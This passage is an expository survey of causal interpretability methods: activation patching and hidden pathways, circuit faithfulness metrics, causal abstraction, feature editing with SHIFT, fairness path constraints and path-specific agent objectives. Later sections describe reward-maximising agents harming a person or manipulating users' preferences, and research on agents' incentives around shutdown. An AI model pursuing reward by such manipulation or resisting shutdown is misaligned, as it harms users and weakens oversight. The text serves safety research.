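Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose that, for one class of inputs, the values of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, (r, 0) and (0, r) are both real states. Combining the first neuron's value from the first state with the second neuron's value from the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Nearly every shape except a box aligned with the neurons' axes has this problem. Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods,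 including sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search, produced unnatural states in real models.

An unnatural state can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then v does not change the layer's result.

A small network from the same paper shows the harmful case. It adds up three hidden units and answers "A" if the sum is above zero. Classes A and B each have two kinds of input. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to a B state, which should turn it into an A state.

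| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B states now give the answer "A". But for the first kind, the whole sum comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every real input. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The intervention produces the expected answer without showing how the network recognises an A.

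A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, an additional signal can trigger a third answer on real inputs only if it is at least 1, but after the intervention any value above 0.75 triggers that answer. An experiment that kept the signal low would not reveal this effect.

One remedy is to move the altered state to the nearest point in the region spanned by real A states. In this network, both altered states move to the midpoint between the two A states, where the sum is 0, and the effect disappears. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the effect came from the unnatural state. But no real input produces the midpoint either, and swapping in a real A state would have given the answer "A". The remedy removes a false success here, but it could also remove a true one.

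Grant and colleagues also added a penalty to distributed alignment search. The penalty grows with the distance between the patched activation and the average of real activations that have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, it brought patched states closer to real ones without reducing the method's accuracy. On an artificial task, directions found using only a penalty of this kind also worked better on new classes. They stress that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

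Distance from real states is a poor guide to which successes are genuine. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and Liu and Chen switched them off to find which successful interventions had relied on them. On a task about pronouns, two common distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 at identifying these false successes, where 0.5 is chance. The false successes tended to be closer to real states than the genuine ones.

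In one set of runs on GPT-2 small, distributed alignment search produced the intended pronoun in 94% to 98% of cases. In nearly all of these, a planted pathway supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers. With a penalty on unusual activity in later layers, the search still succeeded in 87% to 89% of cases, but a planted pathway supplied most of the margin in fewer than 5% of them. Despite the similar success rates, only the search with the penalty mostly used the model's own mechanism.

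Liu and Chen check for hidden pathways by rerunning the intervention while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it shows in real runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the answer's margin disappears. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

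In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range activity. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on subject–verb agreement, where 49 of 154 successes depended on such activity when the search had to avoid the most obvious direction. These results are reassuring for ordinary patching, but the same check detected at most 2.6% of false successes from planted pathways that kept every neuron in range.

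### Stability across methods and samples

Wang and colleagues got a score of 87% for their indirect-object circuit by replacing whole heads' outputs with averages, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Cutting connections instead of whole heads raised the median score to well over 100%. Using outputs from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, and so did ignoring token positions. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

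The score also depends on whether you average the logit differences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 3 and 3. Averaging first gives 3/3, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 300% and 60%, which average 180%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on many prompts.

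The replacement method can determine which circuit counts as correct. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tiny transformers, one of which calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero breaks the calculation, but replacing its signal with the one from another input changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues counted the connection as part of the true circuit, which helps explain why ACDC did poorly when it used replacement signals from a second input. Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit using the same kind of replacement as the search, and ACDC and two other methods then recovered it perfectly.

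Méloux and colleagues examined how circuits vary when only the data change. They resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and searched for a circuit each time. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges in both by the number in at least one, a ratio called the Jaccard index. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges. The averages were higher for new datasets from the same source (0.790) and for paraphrased prompts (0.799).

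Part of this instability comes from variation in the effects across prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was typically about half the mean. For gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. An average over enough prompts can still be reliable. With 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But using a cutoff to turn scores into a circuit magnifies such errors, because an edge just above the cutoff in one sample can fall just below it in the next.

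Changing the search method made an even larger difference. In a small Llama model, on the task of continuing with a later year, two versions of edge attribution found circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only 3 edges. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, so someone who had run only one version would not have known that a very different circuit did about as well. The indirect-object results for this model are less informative, because every circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

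Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

### Transfer to other formats

A stable result may still depend on how the prompts present the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, in four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts gave a few examples, such as "hot → cold", followed by a new word. They came in three formats: English, another language and multiple choice.

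The researchers ranked attention heads in two ways. The first ranking used average indirect effect, which they measured by inserting each head's average activation from intact prompts into prompts with scrambled examples. This measures a sufficient effect. The second ranking used how consistently a head produced similar outputs for prompts about the same relation, whatever their format. The two top-five lists shared no heads in any model, and the top-20 lists shared at most four.

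To see what information each group of heads carried, the researchers summed its heads' outputs on antonym prompts and inserted the sum while Llama 3.1 70B processed the word "salty". For each group, the table shows the token whose probability rose most and the size of that increase in percentage points.

| Format of the antonym prompts | Heads with the largest effects | Heads with the most consistent outputs |
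|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French | Start of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The other formats show that the heads with the largest effects carry the language or layout of the answer as well as the idea of an antonym. With English prompts alone, these heads would seem to represent only the idea of an antonym.

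This doesn't show that the consistent heads are the real mechanism, because they usually changed the answer less when the formats matched and had very little effect on prompts without examples. But the ranking by effect tested each head alone in a scrambled prompt, so it could have missed heads that matter only in combination with others.

### Testing a whole mechanism

An effect size shows how much one part of a network matters. It doesn't show what the part computes or how the parts fit together. Causal abstraction tests a complete proposed algorithm by checking whether it predicts the results of many swaps. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the theory. The test has four steps:

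1. Write the proposed algorithm as a small causal model.
2. Match each of its variables to a part of the network.
3. Give the network one input, but replace one of these parts with its activation from a second input. Make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm.
4. Check whether the outputs agree, and repeat for other inputs and variables.

The proportion of cases in which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

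In their example, a network receives two pairs of shapes and should answer "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The proposed algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and then compares the two results. Take these inputs:

| Input | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, pentagon; triangle, square | Yes | No | False |
| Square, pentagon; triangle, triangle | No | Yes | False |

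Suppose we run the first input but take the result for the second pair from the second input. Both pairs now count as matching, so the algorithm outputs "true". If a group of neurons stores the result for the second pair, copying their activations from the second input should also change the network's output to "true". If the neurons instead store the final answer, the output should stay "false", because both inputs have that answer.

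The total effect between these inputs is zero, so a study that used only pairs with different answers would never run this test. With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs and therefore 6,561 ordered pairs to test for each intermediate variable. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow the algorithm, and it passed every test.

In this theory, mediation analysis is the special case where the model has three variables: an input, a mediator and an output. It can establish that the mediator carries the whole effect, but not what the mediator computes. Ablation has a similar limit. Geiger and colleagues say that ablation studies try to determine whether a model uses a concept but don't describe how.

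High accuracy isn't conclusive either. Researchers often have to learn which directions in the network correspond to the algorithm's variables, and the search may find a hidden pathway, as it did in the planted models. Grant and colleagues also cite an argument by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough mapping can align a network with any algorithm. A convincing test therefore uses a simple mapping, such as a rotation, and measures accuracy on inputs that weren't used to find it.

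### What a report should state

- The effect measured, with its formula, which input the model ran on and which input supplied the activation.
- The component or connection, the token positions, the replacement value and the outcome measure.
- Whether the claim concerns individual prompts or an average, with the spread across prompts and a confidence interval.
- Whether both indirect effects were large, and what other components were free to do.
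- How far the patched states were from real ones, and whether the result survived limits on unusual activity in later layers.
- How much the result changed with new samples, other replacement values and other search methods.
- Which formats and kinds of prompt the researchers tested beyond those they used to find the component.
- For a claim about a whole mechanism, which swaps it predicted and how often the network agreed.

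## Acting on the result by removing a pathway

Once an explanation has passed such checks, a developer can use it to change the system. The necessary indirect effect is the measure that predicts the result of removing an unwanted pathway.

The prediction depends on the removal leaving the mediator at its baseline value and on the rest of the system working as before. Many practical methods break the first condition by deleting the mediator, which also removes whatever it contributed before the input changed. The second condition fails if backup components respond, or if retraining creates another route to the same result.

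### Editing a trained model

Marks and colleagues used their sparse feature circuits to stop a classifier from relying on gender. Their procedure, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
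4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data.

They tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted every label, so the classifier could fit the training data using either gender or profession. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

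The circuit contained 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women, and set them to zero.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

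An agreement of 50% means the answers are unrelated to gender. The first two columns imply that the original classifier correctly labelled 99% of male professors and female nurses but only 24.5% of female professors and male nurses. SHIFT changed these figures to 92.5% and 84.5%.

The features chosen by human judgement worked at least as well as 55 features chosen with the help of gender labels from the balanced data, which gave the same average accuracy but a worst-group accuracy of only 62.9%. Neurons were much less useful. Almost none were interpretable enough to judge, and removing 55 neurons chosen with the gender labels raised accuracy on profession to only 80.6%.

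SHIFT ranks features by the estimated effect of setting each one to zero. This measures necessity relative to zero, rather than to the feature's value on a biography of someone of the other gender. Testing features one at a time can also understate the effect of redundant ones, so the person inspecting the top-ranked features might never see redundant features for gender.

Retraining could have undone the edit, because gender still predicted every label in the training data. Instead, agreement with gender fell slightly, which suggests that the remaining features held little usable information about gender. Retraining the whole language model would be a harder test, since its earlier layers could learn to represent gender in a form that the deleted features don't capture.

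Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test on larger models. The table shows accuracy on profession:

| Model | Original | SHIFT | SHIFT with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 61.9% | 88.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.6% | 72.8% | 94.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.8% | 77.1% | 96.0% |

On both Gemma models, SHIFT brought the gender measure close to 50%, but accuracy on profession hardly improved until the classifier was retrained. The remaining features must already have held the information about profession, but the old classifier's weights made poor use of it. Knowing how much a behaviour depends on a pathway is therefore not enough to predict how well the system will work without it.

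*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes an automated version of SHIFT with the score

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy when trained on balanced data − accuracy before)

By this formula, SHIFT without retraining scores 0.86 on Pythia-70M, 0.13 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.25 on Gemma-2-9B.

Better features may help. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised for a narrow subject and raised the worst-group accuracy on Pythia-70M from 76.0% to 88.5%. But it used labels from the balanced data to choose the features, and SHIFT is meant to work without those labels.

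It is also unclear whether this task needs a causal analysis. Yin and colleagues' own method selects features by fitting a sparse regression to recorded activations, without interventions. On Gemma-2-9B, it took 107 seconds instead of 908 and reached 96.9% after retraining. A simple classifier built on a few autoencoder features reached 95.0%.

### Constraining a predictor during training

A developer can also limit a pathway while the model is learning. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, along paths that people judge unfair. They then fit the model by solving

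maximise L(D; α) subject to ε_low ≤ g(D) ≤ ε_high

Here L(D; α) is the likelihood of the data D under a model with parameters α, g(D) is the estimated effect along the unfair paths, and the two ε values set how much of that effect is tolerated.

Statistics can't determine which paths are unfair. In Nabi and Shpitser's example, gender might affect hiring at a construction firm in three ways: directly, through the number of children an applicant has, or through a test of physical strength. They consider the first two paths unfair and the third reasonable, but a strength test would be unfair for an accounting job. For the direct path, they cite an American court that asked whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of another race "and everything else had been the same", which is a question about Y(x1, M(x0)).

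Nabi and Shpitser tried the method on two datasets. The first, COMPAS, contains records of defendants in Florida, and the task was to predict who would reoffend. They treated the direct path from race as unfair and the path through prior convictions as fair. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black along the direct path multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Limiting this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Leaving race out of the model reduced accuracy to 64.0%.

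The second task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The unfair paths were the direct one from gender and those through marital status. Together they multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16 for men. Constraining this combined effect to the same range reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Leaving out gender kept accuracy at 82%, but the paths through marital status remained.

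Much of that ten-point loss may come from the way the method handles new cases. A new person's education and occupation already reflect the unfair effects, so the constrained model averages over them and predicts from gender, age and nationality alone. Nabi and colleagues later developed a version that fits past and new cases together and can use all the recorded variables. On simulated data, it removed the effect at a much lower cost:

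| Method | Remaining direct effect | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.19 | 1.00 |
| Original constrained method | 0.05 | 3.50 |
| Later method | 0.02 | 1.17 |

The simulation used models of the correct form, which developers can't count on having with real data. In one of Nabi and Shpitser's simulations, the true direct effect was about 3. When the outcome model was wrong, the constrained fit appeared to bring the effect within 0.5 of zero, but a more robust estimator still gave 3.07. The constraint also requires a correct causal graph and a path effect that the data can identify. If a recanting witness prevents identification, Nabi and Shpitser recommend collecting more data, using bounds, or constraining a larger set of paths. They reject changing the graph until the problem goes away.

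Nabi and Shpitser constrain the effect of the unfair paths with all other paths held at baseline, which is the sufficient effect. This constraint can miss discrimination that depends on an interaction. Suppose 60% of men and 2% of women hold a licence, and an employer hires every licensed man and nobody else. With women as the baseline, the sufficient effect of the direct path is 0.02, because the employer would hire only 2% of women if it treated them as men. A tolerance of 0.05 would allow this. But if the employer treated men as women, their hiring rate would fall from 60% to zero, so the necessary effect of the direct path is 0.60. Bounding the necessary effect as well as the sufficient effect would catch this discrimination.

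Retraining can restore part of a removed effect through a path that remains. Let X be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let

W = X + noise, Y = X + W

where the noise has a variance of 0.25. The gap between the groups is 2, half direct and half through W. Deleting X from the formula for Y leaves a gap of 1. But if we refit the model using only W, its coefficient rises to

cov(Y, W) / var(W) = 0.75 / 0.50 = 1.5

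The gap is now 1.5, because W has become a proxy for X and half of the deleted direct effect has returned.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, prevent this by also requiring each permitted path to have the same effect on the prediction as on the real outcome, which would keep the coefficient of W at 1 in the example. For the path through the mediators, they constrain the necessary indirect effect, which they call the "natural indirect effect" and write with the opposite sign. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), which has a similar aim, starts with an unconstrained neural network and tunes it with one penalty on its sensitivity along forbidden paths and another on changes along permitted ones.

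Plečko and Bareinboim also measure how much removing each path reduces accuracy. The reduction depends on the order of removal, so they average over all orders. With American census data on salaries, removing the effect of gender through family status, education and work reduced accuracy the most. Removing the direct effect narrowed the gap between men and women the most per unit of accuracy lost. This comparison matters legally because American employment law may allow an employer to use a variable correlated with gender if the business needs it.

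### Changing what an agent is trained to maximise

An agent trained to maximise a reward may learn to use any pathway that increases it. For example, a recommender system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by making its users' tastes easier to predict. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call these tastes a "delicate" part of the environment, because a good reward for them is hard to write and deliberately influencing them can easily do harm. Their method removes the agent's incentive to influence them deliberately.

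They rely on a result about causal graphs that include an agent's actions and rewards. The agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a directed path runs from its action through that variable to its reward. Let Z be the delicate variable. The method scores an action in four steps:

1. Choose a default action, a0, and a policy for the agent's later actions.
2. Work out Z(a0), the value Z would take after the default action.
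3. Calculate the reward for a candidate action a, letting everything else respond to a but holding Z at Z(a0).
4. Train the agent to choose actions with a high score.

The score is R(a, Z(a0)), where R is the total reward. Subtracting R(a0), which is the same for every candidate, gives the direct effect of choosing a instead of a0. An ordinary agent maximises the total effect, which is the direct effect plus the necessary indirect effect through Z. The new objective drops the indirect effect, so an action's influence on Z does not change its score.

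In the first demonstration, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10. A person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. When the calculation holds the person's position fixed, the short path earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way. The agent still responds to what actually happens. In a version where it acted at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path.

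The second experiment used a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and those who clicked became more likely to return. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but loyalty as legitimate to influence. They tried three estimates of what preferences would have been by default: the starting preferences, the preferences after random recommendations, and a simple rule that made each user's favourite topic slightly more popular at each step.

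All three reduced the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed users the same topics.

The method therefore removes a reason to influence the delicate variable but does not prevent the influence. Farquhar and colleagues say it is safe only if the variable is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm, and they know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) objects that, under definitions of this kind, influence can count as an accidental side effect even when it results from the optimisation, and proposes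 a broader definition of an incentive to influence.

The causal model also has to be right. Designers must decide which variables exist and how they affect each other. Deciding which variables count as delicate is an ethical choice, and designers must be able to observe these variables, which can include beliefs. Over more than one time step, other parts of the environment become recanting witnesses, because they affect the reward both directly and through the delicate variable. Designers then need a simulator or further assumptions to calculate the effect.

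Related methods remove other pathways. *Human Control* (2023) describes an agent that prepares for a possible shutdown instruction but plans as if its actions couldn't affect whether the instruction comes. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent on the immediate results of each action and an overseer's approval of it. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards, whereas an ordinary agent can have one.

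These guarantees hold only if every stage of training keeps the path removed. The estimate of Z(a0) must not depend on the agent's action, or on anything the action changes, because that would restore the path. The same condition applies to selection between models. The simulation periodically copied the recommenders with the best scores and discarded the worst, so Farquhar and colleagues held preferences fixed when they calculated those scores. If a company trained its recommenders this way but chose which version to keep by counting real clicks, it would favour versions that had made users' tastes more predictable.
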